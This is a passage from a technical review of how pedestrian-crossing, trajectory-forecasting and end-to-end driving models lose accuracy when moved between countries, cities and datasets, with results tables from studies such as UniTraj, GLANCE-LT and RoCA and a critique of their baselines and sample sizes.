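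The two countries differed most in waiting time, which was one of the inputs, so a network trained in Germany did not have to predict that people in Tokyo would wait longer. The relationship between the inputs and the accepted gap was also similar. In both countries, people who walked faster or had already missed several gaps accepted shorter ones. Much of the change between the countries was therefore in the inputs (covariate shift), although there was still some change in how they related to the accepted gap (concept shift). For example, among people who had missed more than five gaps, the average accepted gap was 5.4 to 5.8 seconds in Germany and 5.8 to 6.2 seconds in Japan.

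A vehicle usually has to predict whether a pedestrian will take the gap in front of it now, when it is still unknown how much longer the person will wait. The test, however, scored only the gaps that people accepted, and the Tokyo participants' caution showed mainly in the gaps they refused. A model that predicted whether people would accept or refuse each gap might have lost more accuracy on the same data.

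The network's predictions also varied much less than people's real choices. In Germany, the middle half of accepted gaps spanned 3.0 seconds, while the middle half of predictions spanned only 1.5 seconds for the network and 0.7 for the random forest. A model that predicts about six seconds for nearly everyone will transfer well between any two places where the average is about six seconds. But it will miss the pedestrians who matter most for safety, those who step into four-second gaps, and there were more of them in Saarbrücken than in Tokyo.

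### Pooling the data or labeling the country

Developers with data from both countries can train one forecaster per country, or train one on the pooled data, with or without the country as an input. Zhang and colleagues compared these three options with a fourth, which sorts crossings into groups without using the country. Their method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every crossing as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. To predict gaps and zebra use, they grouped crossings by their inputs. To predict paths, they grouped the paths, then trained a classifier to predict which group a new pedestrian belongs to.

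The table averages the neural networks' results over both countries, with different people in the training and test data. The path predictions use only the inputs available before the pedestrian enters the road.

| Training | Accepted gap, average error | Use of zebra crossing, accuracy | Path, ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per country | 1.082 s | 94.1% | 0.79 m |
| Pooled | 1.064 s | 95.2% | 0.75 m |
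| Pooled, with a country label | 1.076 s | 94.1% | 0.72 m |
| Pooled, with groups from clustering | 1.055 s | 94.8% | 0.68 m |

Networks trained on pooled data from Germany and Japan did better on every task than networks trained on each country separately, even though the two populations behave differently. The main reason may be that each pooled network had about twice as much training data. For gaps, the improvement came from Germany, where the error fell from 1.132 to 1.080 seconds, while in Japan it rose slightly.

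Adding the country label made the pooled networks better at predicting paths but worse at predicting gaps and zebra use. Clustering improved path prediction more than the country label did. With three clusters, the groups corresponded to people who used the zebra crossing, crossed directly, or took a path in between. All three types of crossing appear in both countries. The lowest path error before road entry, 0.63 m, came from a random forest that first predicted whether the person would use the zebra crossing.

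A country label is also useless for a country that was not in the training data. The groups might still apply there, since people elsewhere also choose between a marked crossing and the shortest way across, but data from two countries and one virtual street are not enough to show this.

### Footage from India

Saarbrücken and Tokyo are in rich countries with orderly traffic, as are the places where researchers filmed many driving datasets. *CROWD* (2026), which describes the worldwide dashcam collection that Alam and colleagues used, lists earlier datasets from Northern Virginia, New York, Toronto and Munich, among others. Low yielding rates in Turkey motivated Cangut and Alver's work, but they first trained their forecaster on JAAD and PIE, then trained it further and tested it on PSI, and they don't describe any of these datasets as including Turkey. Their best F1 score of 0.85 therefore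 doesn't measure how well the forecaster would work at a Turkish crosswalk.

Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, introduced a dataset of Indian traffic drawn from more than 100 hours of driving, by day and night, with over 5,000 annotated pedestrians. Most of the pedestrians were at places with neither a signal nor a crosswalk. In one example, a pedestrian starts to cross, then pauses and lets the car go first, whereas in a similar scene from the PIE dataset, the driver gives way and the pedestrian crosses.

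Eight crossing forecasters were tested on JAAD, PIE and the Indian data. PCPA, which combines images, pose and position, did best on the Indian data, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. MaskPCPA, a related forecaster, matched PCPA on PIE but reached only 0.61 on the Indian data.

This result shows that Indian crossings are harder to predict even with local training data. It doesn't measure transfer, because the researchers appear to have trained and tested each forecaster on the same dataset. If a forecaster trained in Toronto dropped from 0.86 at home to 0.65 in India, most of the drop would be due to the harder crossings rather than a failure to transfer, because a local forecaster would score only 0.71.

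Some of the difficulty comes from darkness rather than from how people behave. PCPA's AUC in India was 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night, and PIE has no night footage. Using only the daytime scenes from India reduces the gap with PIE from 15 points to 12 and the gap with JAAD from 8 to 5, though JAAD includes a few night clips. Cars hiding part of the pedestrian changed the AUC by only about one point.

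The lack of traffic signals does not explain the low scores either. Bokkasam and colleagues suggest that signals and crosswalks make pedestrians easier to predict, but PCPA did better in Indian scenes without signals (0.72) than in scenes with them (0.66). The gap was larger for I3D (0.64 against 0.48). Signals are rarer in India, so the models may have had less training data for them, or pedestrians there may not follow them.

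Newer datasets cover more places. *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses surveillance footage from several countries and regions, recorded where pedestrians and vehicles mix closely. Fixed cameras avoid a problem with dashcams, where the recording car affects what the pedestrian does. But a predictor in a vehicle works from a street-level view, so moving a model between the two kinds of footage adds a change of viewpoint to any change of place.

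### Do vision-language models transfer better?

Vision-language models learn from huge amounts of images and text, and can answer questions about an image, such as whether the person in a red box is about to cross. They may have an advantage in new places because their training covers far more of the world than JAAD or PIE. The results so far are mixed. In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4V, with no training on the task, did worse on JAAD than specialized forecasters. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) later reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without training on the task, did better on JAAD than existing methods. But JAAD has been public since 2016, so Gemini's training data may have included some of it.

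In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), vision language models without task training did worse than a specialized forecaster on video from virtual reality. After training on the task, the best of them beat the forecaster by 9% in accuracy. Task training therefore still helps, so the question of where the training data comes from remains.

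In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) trained crossing forecasters on PIE and tested them on JAAD, which mostly meant moving from Toronto to Kremenchuk. Their own forecaster is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model that they trained further on PIE and instructed to check seven cues, including where the pedestrian is looking, whether other people are crossing and how fast the car is moving. They compared it with TrEP and PVIM, which rely mainly on the motion of the pedestrian and the car, and with ViCross, another vision-language model. The table gives the AUC for forecasts one to four seconds ahead, first on PIE and then on JAAD.

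| Forecaster | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87; 0.61 | 0.88; 0.58 | 0.87; 0.44 | 0.83; 0.47 |
| PVIM | 0.89; 0.58 | 0.88; 0.59 | 0.84; 0.48 | 0.82; 0.55 |
| ViCross, as released | 0.74; 0.44 | 0.74; 0.38 | 0.73; 0.35 | 0.71; 0.48 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model only | 0.85; 0.60 | 0.86; 0.66 | 0.83; 0.57 | 0.78; 0.63 |

The motion-based forecasters did better than GLANCE-LT on PIE at almost every range, but at three and four seconds on JAAD they did about as well as guessing. Vinkestijn and You attribute this to what pedestrians do before they cross. Four seconds ahead, 38% of crossers in PIE were moving toward the road, compared with 30% of non-crossers. The gap in head direction was larger, with 73% of crossers and 37% of non-crossers having their heads turned toward the road. A model that uses head direction therefore has a stronger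 cue at long range, and perhaps one that varies less between cities.

The advantage on JAAD is small and uncertain, because there were only 59 test cases at four seconds, about 20 of them crossers. With so few cases, an AUC near 0.5 would typically vary by about 0.08 by chance, which is also the difference between GLANCE-LT and PVIM. GLANCE-LT was right in 65% of these cases, while always predicting "not cross" would have been right in 66%. The test was also not fully zero-shot, because the researchers used half of the JAAD cases to choose the score above which a forecast counts as "cross." That choice does not affect the AUC of a single forecaster. ViCross did worse than guessing throughout, so using a vision-language model is not enough by itself.

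JAAD and PIE still differ in whom they include, so this test has the same weakness as the 2022 test. A cleaner test of a new country would leave all Indian footage out of training and use it only for testing. *PedestrianQA* (Mishra, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) instead trained a smaller vision-language model on 10,251 examples from JAAD, PIE, the Indian dataset and TITAN. Training improved the model's predictions across the four datasets, but it had already trained on Indian footage before it was tested there.

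GLANCE-LT also depends heavily on the car's speed, a cue that may not transfer. When predicting two seconds ahead on PIE, it had an AUC of 0.87 with speed as its only cue, 0.86 with all seven cues, and 0.64 with none. Vinkestijn and You note that prompted models in an earlier study, *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025), also relied strongly on speed.

The car's speed helps predict whether a pedestrian will cross because it reflects a human driver's decisions. A driver in Toronto who slows down has often noticed someone about to cross, so the forecaster is partly using the driver's judgment. Where few drivers yield, a car's steady speed is much weaker evidence of whether the pedestrian will walk. In an automated vehicle, speed is partly circular evidence, because the driving policy may have slowed the car in response to the forecaster's own earlier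 prediction.

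## How much accuracy do trajectory forecasters lose in a new city?

Trajectory forecasters also tend to lose accuracy in a new place. In published tests on vehicles, the error of a forecaster trained elsewhere ranges from almost the same as that of one trained locally to more than three times as large.

As with the crossing forecasters tested on Indian footage, a high error in the target city doesn't by itself show a failure to transfer, because some places are harder for every forecaster. Researchers therefore need to compare the transferred forecaster's error with that of a forecaster of the same design that trained in the target city, using the same test recordings:

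relative loss = (transferred error − local error) / local error

### Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted several driving datasets to one format, with two seconds of past motion, six seconds to predict and map points every half meter. Most of their tests move a forecaster between datasets, but one moves it between cities within a single dataset, nuPlan. Using a single dataset removes many differences in how companies record and label traffic. For this test they trained AutoBot, a small neural network, on 10,000 examples from each of three cities.

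AutoBot predicts six possible paths for a vehicle and gives each a probability. The score is the final displacement error, in meters, of the predicted path closest to the actual one, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is that prediction's probability. Lower scores are better.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
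| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In Boston, the forecaster trained locally scores 2.2 and the one trained in Pittsburgh scores 2.7, a relative loss of (2.7 − 2.2) / 2.2, or 23%. The loss for the forecaster trained in Singapore is 59%. Comparing the Pittsburgh forecaster's score in Boston with its score in Pittsburgh (2.4) would understate the loss, at about 13%, because Boston is the easier city, at least for forecasters tested in the city where they were trained.

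The penalty also makes the percentage losses look smaller. In the tests between datasets, it usually added about 0.8 to AutoBot's score, whether the model was tested on the dataset it was trained on or on a different one. If it added the same amount here, the distances alone would be 1.4 m for the local forecaster, 1.9 m for the one from Pittsburgh (a loss of about 36%) and 2.7 m for the one from Singapore (about 93%).

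The forecaster trained in Singapore has the worst average score, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Singapore's traffic keeping left. That is plausible, but it can't explain why the forecaster trained in Boston has a larger relative loss in Pittsburgh (71%) than in Singapore (62%). Transfer also works much better from Pittsburgh to Boston than in the other direction. Some of this may be chance, because the study used one small network and 10,000 examples per city.

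### Roads, cities and countries

The smallest move is between two California freeways, I-80 and US-101. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained three forecasters on each freeway and tested them on the other. The best forecaster, also called SWIFT, had a root mean square error of 3.21 m on US-101 and 3.18 m on I-80 when predicting five seconds ahead. This measure is similar to displacement error but gives more weight to large misses.

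SWIFT's average error is 16% higher when it trains on one freeway and is tested on the other than when it trains and is tested on both, where its error is 2.75 m. For the other two forecasters, the increases are 17% and 21%. The baseline is training on both freeways because there is no score for a forecaster trained and tested on the same one. These are rough estimates of the loss, partly because the forecasters trained on both freeways also had more training data.

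Forecasters can lose far more accuracy when they move between datasets, even within the United States. Feng and colleagues trained MTR, a network with 60 million parameters, separately on Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which both come from US cities. On the Waymo data, the version trained on Argoverse 2 had an error score of 4.68, compared with 2.13 for the version trained on Waymo. That 120% increase is larger than any of the losses between Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. The companies that built the datasets chose and labeled their scenes differently, and a common file format doesn't remove those differences.

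Pedestrian forecasts lost less accuracy in the same move. AutoBot's final error, without the penalty, rose from 1.28 to 1.75 m (37%) for pedestrians and from 1.65 to 3.59 m (118%) for vehicles. This may be because pedestrians' paths depend less than vehicles' on the layout of lanes and junctions, which varies from place to place.

Selzer and Flohr (2026) tested transfer between countries in *DeepUrban*, using drone recordings that one company had processed in the same way. They trained the forecaster ScePT at a crowded junction in Munich and tested it at an intersection in San Francisco. Its average displacement error for vehicles was 0.15 m, compared with 0.11 m for a version trained on data from San Francisco and three German sites. For pedestrians, the errors were 0.09 m and 0.08 m, respectively. The test set was tiny, probably about 21 scenes of 20 seconds each, and no version was trained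 on San Francisco data alone.

| What changed | Move | Local score | Transferred score | Relative loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Between I-80 and US-101, average of both directions | 2.75 (both roads pooled) | 3.20 | 16% | Wang and colleagues |
| City | Pittsburgh to Boston | 2.2 | 2.7 | 23% | Feng and colleagues |
| City | Boston to Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 4.1 | 71% | Feng and colleagues |
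| Dataset, within the US | Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 2.08 | 3.63 | 75% | Feng and colleagues |
| Dataset, within the US | Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 2.13 | 4.68 | 120% | Feng and colleagues |
| Country | Munich to San Francisco | 0.11 (with German sites) | 0.15 | 36% | Selzer and Flohr |
| Country | Boston to Singapore | 2.1 | 3.4 | 62% | Feng and colleagues |
| Country | Pittsburgh to Singapore | 2.1 | 3.5 | 67% | Feng and colleagues |
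| Country | Singapore to Boston | 2.2 | 3.5 | 59% | Feng and colleagues |
| Country | Singapore to Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 4.9 | 104% | Feng and colleagues |

The studies use different measures, so only their relative losses are roughly comparable. The evidence is thin for all three kinds of move. The only test between two roads is on freeways, and the only single-dataset test between two cities in the same country is between Pittsburgh and Boston. The tests between countries cover the United States, Singapore and Germany. None of them evaluates a forecaster in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, so they don't show how well one trained in Pittsburgh would predict the weaving traffic of New Delhi.

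Forecasters don't reliably lose more accuracy when the new city is in another country. A change of country may still matter, but differences between cities and between datasets are large enough to hide its effect.

### When the local forecaster is weak

A small relative loss can mean that the transferred forecaster is good or that the local one is poor. nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has only 32,000 vehicle paths for training, while Waymo has 1.8 million. On nuScenes, the version of MTR trained on Waymo scored 3.10, which is 8% worse than the local version's 2.86. But a version trained on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together scored 2.27. The transferred version is 37% worse than this combined version, and the local one is 26% worse.

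Selzer and Flohr's results on nuScenes are more extreme. Average vehicle error was 0.59 m after local training and 0.60 m after training only on Munich data, a relative loss of about 2%. Training the same network on both datasets cut the error to 0.33 m, so both single-dataset forecasters were much less accurate than the network could be with more data.

The right baseline depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to record data in a new city needs to know how accurate a forecaster could be there if trained on the data they could realistically collect. A baseline trained on a large local dataset gives a better estimate of how much accuracy a forecaster loses from the move itself.

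### Does more training data close the gap?

Pooling datasets usually helps. Adding Argoverse 2 and Waymo to the nuScenes training data improved MTR's score on nuScenes by 21%. Pooling improved its score on Argoverse 2 by 4% over training on Argoverse 2 alone, and didn't improve its score on Waymo. But the pooled training data always included data from the dataset used for testing, so these gains don't show how well MTR would do in a new city.

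A better test adds source data while keeping target data out of training. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo examples and, separately, on all 1.8 million. The larger training set improved its score on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23 (lower is better). Forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 itself also improved with more data, from 2.90 with 30,000 examples to 2.51 with 180,000. Relative to these local forecasters, the loss from training on Waymo fell from 39% to 29%, a reduction of only about a quarter with sixty times as much source data.

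The variety of the training data matters as well as its size. When each version was trained on 30,000 examples from a single dataset, the Waymo version still transferred better to nuScenes and Argoverse 2 than the other transferred versions. Turns are about twice as common in Waymo as in the other two datasets, and fewer of its paths are easy to predict by extrapolating past motion. On nuScenes, pooling the datasets also helped most with turns. MTR's score improved from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight paths.

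Much of this loss looks like covariate shift. A forecaster trained on few U-turns will predict them badly in any city, including its home city, and examples from another city can help even if drivers there behave somewhat differently.

Training on more places doesn't always help, though. When Selzer and Flohr added two more German sites to the Munich training data, prediction error for vehicles in San Francisco rose from 0.15 to 0.18 m. One of the added sites was a parking area, where driving is often irregular, so the variety it added may not have been useful for an American intersection.

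### A case where more data seemed to hurt

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, found that forecasters trained on Waymo did surprisingly badly on Argoverse 2, although they had more than twice as many training examples as forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. For both datasets, the forecasters had to predict 4.1 seconds of motion from the previous five seconds. The table shows the average displacement error for the top-ranked path of the researchers' own forecaster, EP-Q.

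| EP-Q trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 m | 1.139 m |
| Waymo | 1.464 m | 0.821 m |

Yao and colleagues compared each forecaster's error on another dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on. Error was 78% higher on the other dataset for forecasters trained on Waymo, and 2% lower for those trained on Argoverse 2. The researchers suggest that the Waymo task was easier, because five seconds of history may already include the difficult maneuver, and that the Waymo recordings were less noisy.

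If so, the comparison mixes the accuracy lost by switching datasets with the difficulty of the test. On Argoverse 2, EP-Q was 26% worse when trained on Waymo than when trained on Argoverse 2 itself, and on Waymo it was 39% worse when trained on Argoverse 2 than when trained on Waymo. EP-Q therefore lost less when it trained on Waymo, the larger dataset, which is the opposite of the pattern in the raw changes.

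The measured loss depends on the baseline. On Argoverse 2, a larger network called QCNet had a local error of only 0.902 m, and the error of EP-Q trained on Waymo was 62% higher. On Waymo, QCNet and EP-Q did equally well locally, so the loss stays at 39%. The results don't establish whether more data makes transfer better or worse.

### Do simple models lose less?

EP-Q is much simpler than most recent forecasters. It represents paths as polynomial curves, which are too smooth to follow every small error in the measurements. It has 345,000 parameters, while QCNet has about 7.6 million.

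Yao and colleagues found that EP-Q lost less accuracy than QCNet when both were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. Taking the best of six predicted paths, EP-Q's final error rose by 0.39 m and QCNet's by 0.52 m. But EP-Q had a larger error on Waymo, so their errors on Argoverse 2 were almost equal, at about 1.20 and 1.21 m. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to QCNet, because the researchers had to limit it to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene to fit in memory when training on Waymo.

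Feng and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. MTR, which has 40 times as many parameters as AutoBot, did better on all three datasets when both models were trained and tested on the same one. After transfer to a different dataset, AutoBot did better in four of six cases, once by a negligible margin, and MTR did better in the two transfers to nuScenes. A smaller network seems to be less accurate on the dataset it was trained on, with an uncertain advantage on others.

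The strongest result for simple methods is in predicting pedestrians' paths. *TRAJEVO* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short programs that predict paths by explicit rules. The system starts from the assumption that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The language model writes variations, the system scores them on recorded paths, and the language model combines and edits the better ones. One resulting program combines averaged recent speed, slight turns, avoidance of other people and gradual slowing.

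The researchers developed the rules on ETH-UCY, five pedestrian scenes from Switzerland and Cyprus. The usual test on these scenes already involves some transfer, because models are trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth. The researchers then tested the rules and several neural networks on overhead video from Stanford University's campus. The table gives the average displacement error for the best of 20 predicted paths.

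| Forecaster | Type | ETH-UCY | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajEvo | Evolved rules | 0.36 m | 12.65 pixels |
| EigenTrajectory | Neural network | 0.21 m | 14.55 pixels |
| Constant velocity with random variation | Fixed rule | 0.47 m | 16.28 pixels |
| MoFlow | Neural network | 0.20 m | 17.14 pixels |
| Trajectron++ | Neural network | 0.31 m | 46.84 pixels |

MoFlow was the most accurate on ETH-UCY, but at Stanford it was less accurate than a rule that assumes constant velocity and adds random variation. TrajEvo's rules were the most accurate there, with 13% less error than the best neural network. They also run in under a millisecond on one processor core, so a robot without a graphics card could use them.

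Simple models can transfer poorly. The social force model, an older set of handwritten rules that treats people as particles pushed by attraction and repulsion, had an error of 33.64 pixels at Stanford. We have no score for a forecaster trained on Stanford data, so we can't calculate a relative loss or tell how close TrajEvo came to what local training could achieve.

The scoring may also favor TrajEvo. It counts only the best of 20 predicted paths, which rewards a forecaster for covering many possibilities even if it can't identify the likely ones. While developing the rules, the system gave the language model data on which of the 20 paths most often came closest, so the model could improve the spread directly. A vehicle would still need to know which paths are likely, because it can't brake for all 20.

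Trajectron++ had about two and a half times the error of constant-velocity prediction, which had an error of 18.82 pixels. So large an error is more likely due to a mismatch in scale or coordinates than to pedestrian behavior, which is unlikely to differ that much between California and Switzerland or Cyprus.

### Can developers predict which data will transfer?

Testing every possible source takes a lot of work. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict the results from the recordings. They used 24 datasets from eight countries, including pedestrian scenes, city streets and highways.

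The researchers first trained a network to compress each road user's motion and surroundings into 32 numbers. The network had to reconstruct the past motion and predict the future motion from those numbers, which forced it to keep the information that matters for forecasting. The researchers then described each dataset by the average of each number and how the numbers vary together, as if they followed a bell curve in 32 dimensions.

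To compare two datasets, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. With a single number instead of 32, the formula would be:

D(target‖source) = ln(σ_s/σ_t) + (σ_t² + (μ_t − μ_s)²) / (2σ_s²) − ½

Here μ is the average and σ the spread, with t for the target and s for the source. If both averages are equal, the target's spread is 1 and the source's is 3, the divergence is 0.65, because the source covers the target's narrower range. Swapping the source and target raises it to 2.9, because the source then misses much of the target's variation.

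Real datasets show the same asymmetry. The divergence is 358 with Waymo as the source and nuScenes as the target, and 36,602 with the roles reversed. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' results for MTR, which was 8% worse than the local version when moved from Waymo to nuScenes and 246% worse when moved from nuScenes to Waymo.

Westny and colleagues then trained a smaller version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 transfers. Pairs with a higher divergence generally had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The ratio of the two datasets' average speeds, which is much easier to calculate, had a correlation of 0.62 with the errors.

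These correlations use the raw error in the target, not the error relative to a local forecaster's, so part of the relationship could come from targets that are hard for every forecaster. The pairs also include extreme transfers, such as from walking students to motorway traffic. A measure that detects those mismatches might be much less useful for choosing between Boston and Pittsburgh.

A second test avoids the first problem by comparing different sources on the same target. For each target, the researchers picked the source with the lowest divergence. This source was among the three best for 83% of targets, and its error was on average 21% higher than the best source's. The error was 70% higher than the best when they picked the source with the closest average speed, and 243% higher when they picked the largest dataset.

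A suitable source dataset can come from another country. The German highway datasets resembled one another, but a Chinese highway dataset was grouped with I-80 and US-101 from California. Westny and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and Californian recordings share patterns of traffic flow. A developer preparing a forecaster for a congested highway in China may therefore do better to start with recordings of congestion in California than with recordings of fast traffic in Germany.

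## What happens when a complete driving system is moved to a new city?

A prediction error matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. A driving policy that brakes for everyone near the curb will be safe but slow, even if its predictions are wrong for half of them. Tests of a complete driving system measure the combined effect of all its errors, but they make it harder to tell which part failed.

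### Boston and Singapore on recorded drives

Many research systems are now end-to-end, meaning that a single network takes in camera images and outputs the path the vehicle should follow. The nuScenes dataset is convenient for testing whether these systems transfer, because it has recordings from Boston and Singapore, and researchers can train a system on one city and test it on the other. The move changes the country, the roads and the side of the road people drive on.

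In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested two such systems, VAD and SparseDrive, in both directions. Each system planned three seconds ahead, with two positions per second. They measured the average distance in meters between the planned positions and those of the human driver who made the recording. They also measured the collision rate, the percentage of cases in which the planned path would hit another vehicle. Their collision rate doesn't count pedestrians.

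In these tests, the system plans a path for each recorded moment but never controls the car. The car follows the path its human driver took, and nobody nearby reacts to the system's plan. Suppose the driver pulls out from a standstill into a gap, accelerating at 2 m/s², while the system would have waited. After three seconds, the system's planned position is 9 m from the driver's. That error could mean the system is more cautious than local drivers or that it failed to recognize the road. If the system is more assertive than local drivers, the test can't show whether they would brake for it.

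A model can also score well on distance without using camera images. AD-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own motion instead, had an average error of 0.66 m when researchers trained and tested it on both cities together, compared with 0.65 m for SparseDrive. The difference was larger on turns, where AD-MLP's error was 1.13 m and SparseDrive's was 0.85 m.

### What RoCA adds

RoCA is an extra module that Yasarla and colleagues attach to an existing system during training. It stores 7,168 example paths from human driving, sorted into groups such as similar left turns, and learns a description of the kind of scene that goes with each path. Given a new scene, it finds the right group and predicts a path from the stored ones:

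predicted path = w + k(e, B) K⁻¹ (W − w)

Here w is the group's average path, W the stored paths, B the stored scenes and e the new scene. The term k(e, B) measures how similar the new scene is to each stored one, and K measures how similar the stored scenes are to one another. Suppose only one stored path is relevant and it ends 14 m ahead, while the group's average path ends 10 m ahead. If the similarity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted path ends 12 m ahead. If the new scene is unlike any stored scene, the similarity is close to 0 and the prediction is close to the 10 m average. The method, a Gaussian process, also gives an uncertainty, which is highest for unfamiliar scenes.

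The researchers then trained the driving system to match both the module's predictions and the human driver's paths. In a new city where nobody has processed the drivers' paths, the module's predictions can replace them, so the system can adapt from camera images alone. The table gives the average distance and the collision rate for each version. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the system further on drivers' paths from the target city.

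| System | Version | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Zero-shot | 1.25 m; 0.43% | 1.16 m; 0.22% |
| VAD | Fine-tuned | 1.19 m; 0.26% | 1.11 m; 0.19% |
| VAD with RoCA | Zero-shot | 1.18 m; 0.21% | 1.01 m; 0.20% |
| VAD with RoCA | Adapted from images alone | 1.03 m; 0.19% | 0.95 m; 0.17% |
| VAD with RoCA | Fine-tuned | 0.95 m; 0.18% | 0.89 m; 0.17% |
| SparseDrive | Zero-shot | 0.90 m; 0.17% | 1.01 m; 0.24% |
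| SparseDrive | Fine-tuned | 0.54 m; 0.11% | 0.67 m; 0.12% |
| SparseDrive with RoCA | Zero-shot | 0.79 m; 0.15% | 0.89 m; 0.16% |
| SparseDrive with RoCA | Adapted from images alone | 0.71 m; 0.13% | 0.69 m; 0.12% |
| SparseDrive with RoCA | Fine-tuned | 0.49 m; 0.10% | 0.51 m; 0.10% |

Yasarla and colleagues give no score for a system trained only in the target city, so we can't calculate the relative loss exactly. The closest substitute is the fine-tuned SparseDrive, although it learned from both cities. The zero-shot version's error was 66% higher than the fine-tuned version's in Singapore and 51% higher in Boston. These figures are close to the 62% and 59% losses for Feng and colleagues' forecaster between the same two cities.

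VAD does not transfer well, even though the same calculation gives a loss of only 4% to 5%. The loss is small because the baseline is a fine-tuned version of VAD, and fine-tuning improved VAD little. Even after fine-tuning, its error was 1.19 m in Singapore and 1.11 m in Boston, while a version trained on both cities from the start averaged 0.91 m.

Without any data from the new city, RoCA reduced SparseDrive's error by about 12%, both in the move to Singapore and in the move to Boston. When the researchers trained and tested SparseDrive on both cities together, RoCA reduced its error by only 3%, so the module seems to help particularly with the change of city. RoCA helped VAD more when the training data included both cities, reducing its error by 16%, compared with 5% in the move to Singapore and 13% in the move to Boston. Some of the apparent improvement in transfer therefore comes from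 RoCA making the system better in general.

Adapting from images alone brought SparseDrive's error in Boston down to 0.69 m, almost as low as ordinary fine-tuning did. The module learned its paths from drivers in the source city, so it had no examples of how Bostonians drive. This suggests that much of the loss of accuracy came from unfamiliar-looking scenes rather than local driving habits. In Singapore, adapting from images gave only about half the improvement that fine-tuning did.

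A small amount of data from the target city helped much more with RoCA than without it. Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary SparseDrive on a random 5% of the Singapore training data, probably about 500 recorded moments. Its error barely changed (0.89 m), and its collision rate rose from 0.17% to 0.20%. With RoCA, and with the 5% chosen from the scenes where the module was least certain, the error was 0.67 m and the collision rate 0.14%. In Boston, fine-tuning on 15% of the data, chosen the same way, gave the same error as using all of it, 0.51 m.

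### Three districts of Singapore

Averages for a whole city can hide large differences within it. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and tested it separately on recordings from three districts of Singapore. They then let the system adapt while it processed the recordings.

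| Test location | Distance, before and after adaptation | Collision rate, before and after adaptation | Share of added distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m; – | 0.01%; – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m; 1.25 m | 0.51%; 0.47% | 10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m; 0.90 m | 0.45%; 0.25% | 36% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m; 0.98 m | 0.10%; 0.06% | 21% |

The error was 74% higher in One-North than in Boston, and 116% higher in Holland Village. Between the three Singapore districts, the error differed by up to 0.26 m, more than half the difference between Boston and One-North. Traffic law and the side of the road people drive on are the same in all three districts, so they can't explain why the system did worse in Holland Village than in One-North, but differences in road layout, traffic or lighting might.

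For comparison, Fang and colleagues also tested the released version of SparseDrive, which had trained on both cities, on images with heavy artificial snow added. Its error rose from about 0.6 m to 0.85 m. Moving to any of the three districts increased error more than the snow did.

These increases use the system's own score in Boston as the baseline, so they would overstate the loss if Singapore were harder to drive in. That seems unlikely for SparseDrive, since the fine-tuned version that Yasarla and colleagues tested had a lower error in Singapore than in Boston. However, their zero-shot error for all of Singapore, 0.90 m, is lower than the error in any single district here. The two groups must have trained or scored the system differently, so their figures in meters can't be compared directly.

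The collision rates look more dramatic than they are because they are based on few collisions. nuScenes has about 6,000 test moments, and Fang and colleagues average collisions at one, two and three seconds ahead. If Boston makes up the same share of the test data as of the training data (56%), a single collision at one of those points would produce its 0.01% rate. If the rest of the test data is split evenly among the other districts, Holland Village's 0.51% comes from about 14 collisions and Queenstown's 0.10% from about three, and one bad plan can account for up to three collisions. The rise from Boston is probably real, but the counts are too small to establish that it is fiftyfold.

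A lower distance error doesn't always mean a lower collision rate. One-North and Queenstown have almost the same distance error, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Fang and colleagues also tested the Boston-trained system on the Singapore scenes where road users interact most closely, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. In these scenes, the system's plans stayed closer to the human driver's path than in any district as a whole, with a distance error of only 0.84 m, but the collision rate was higher than in any district, at 1.15%.

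Adaptation cut that collision rate to 0.29%, but the sample is again too small to tell how much adaptation helped. Before adaptation, the system collided less often in artificial fog (0.51%) than in clear images (1.15%), which can only be explained by a few cases determining the result.

### How the system adapts while it drives

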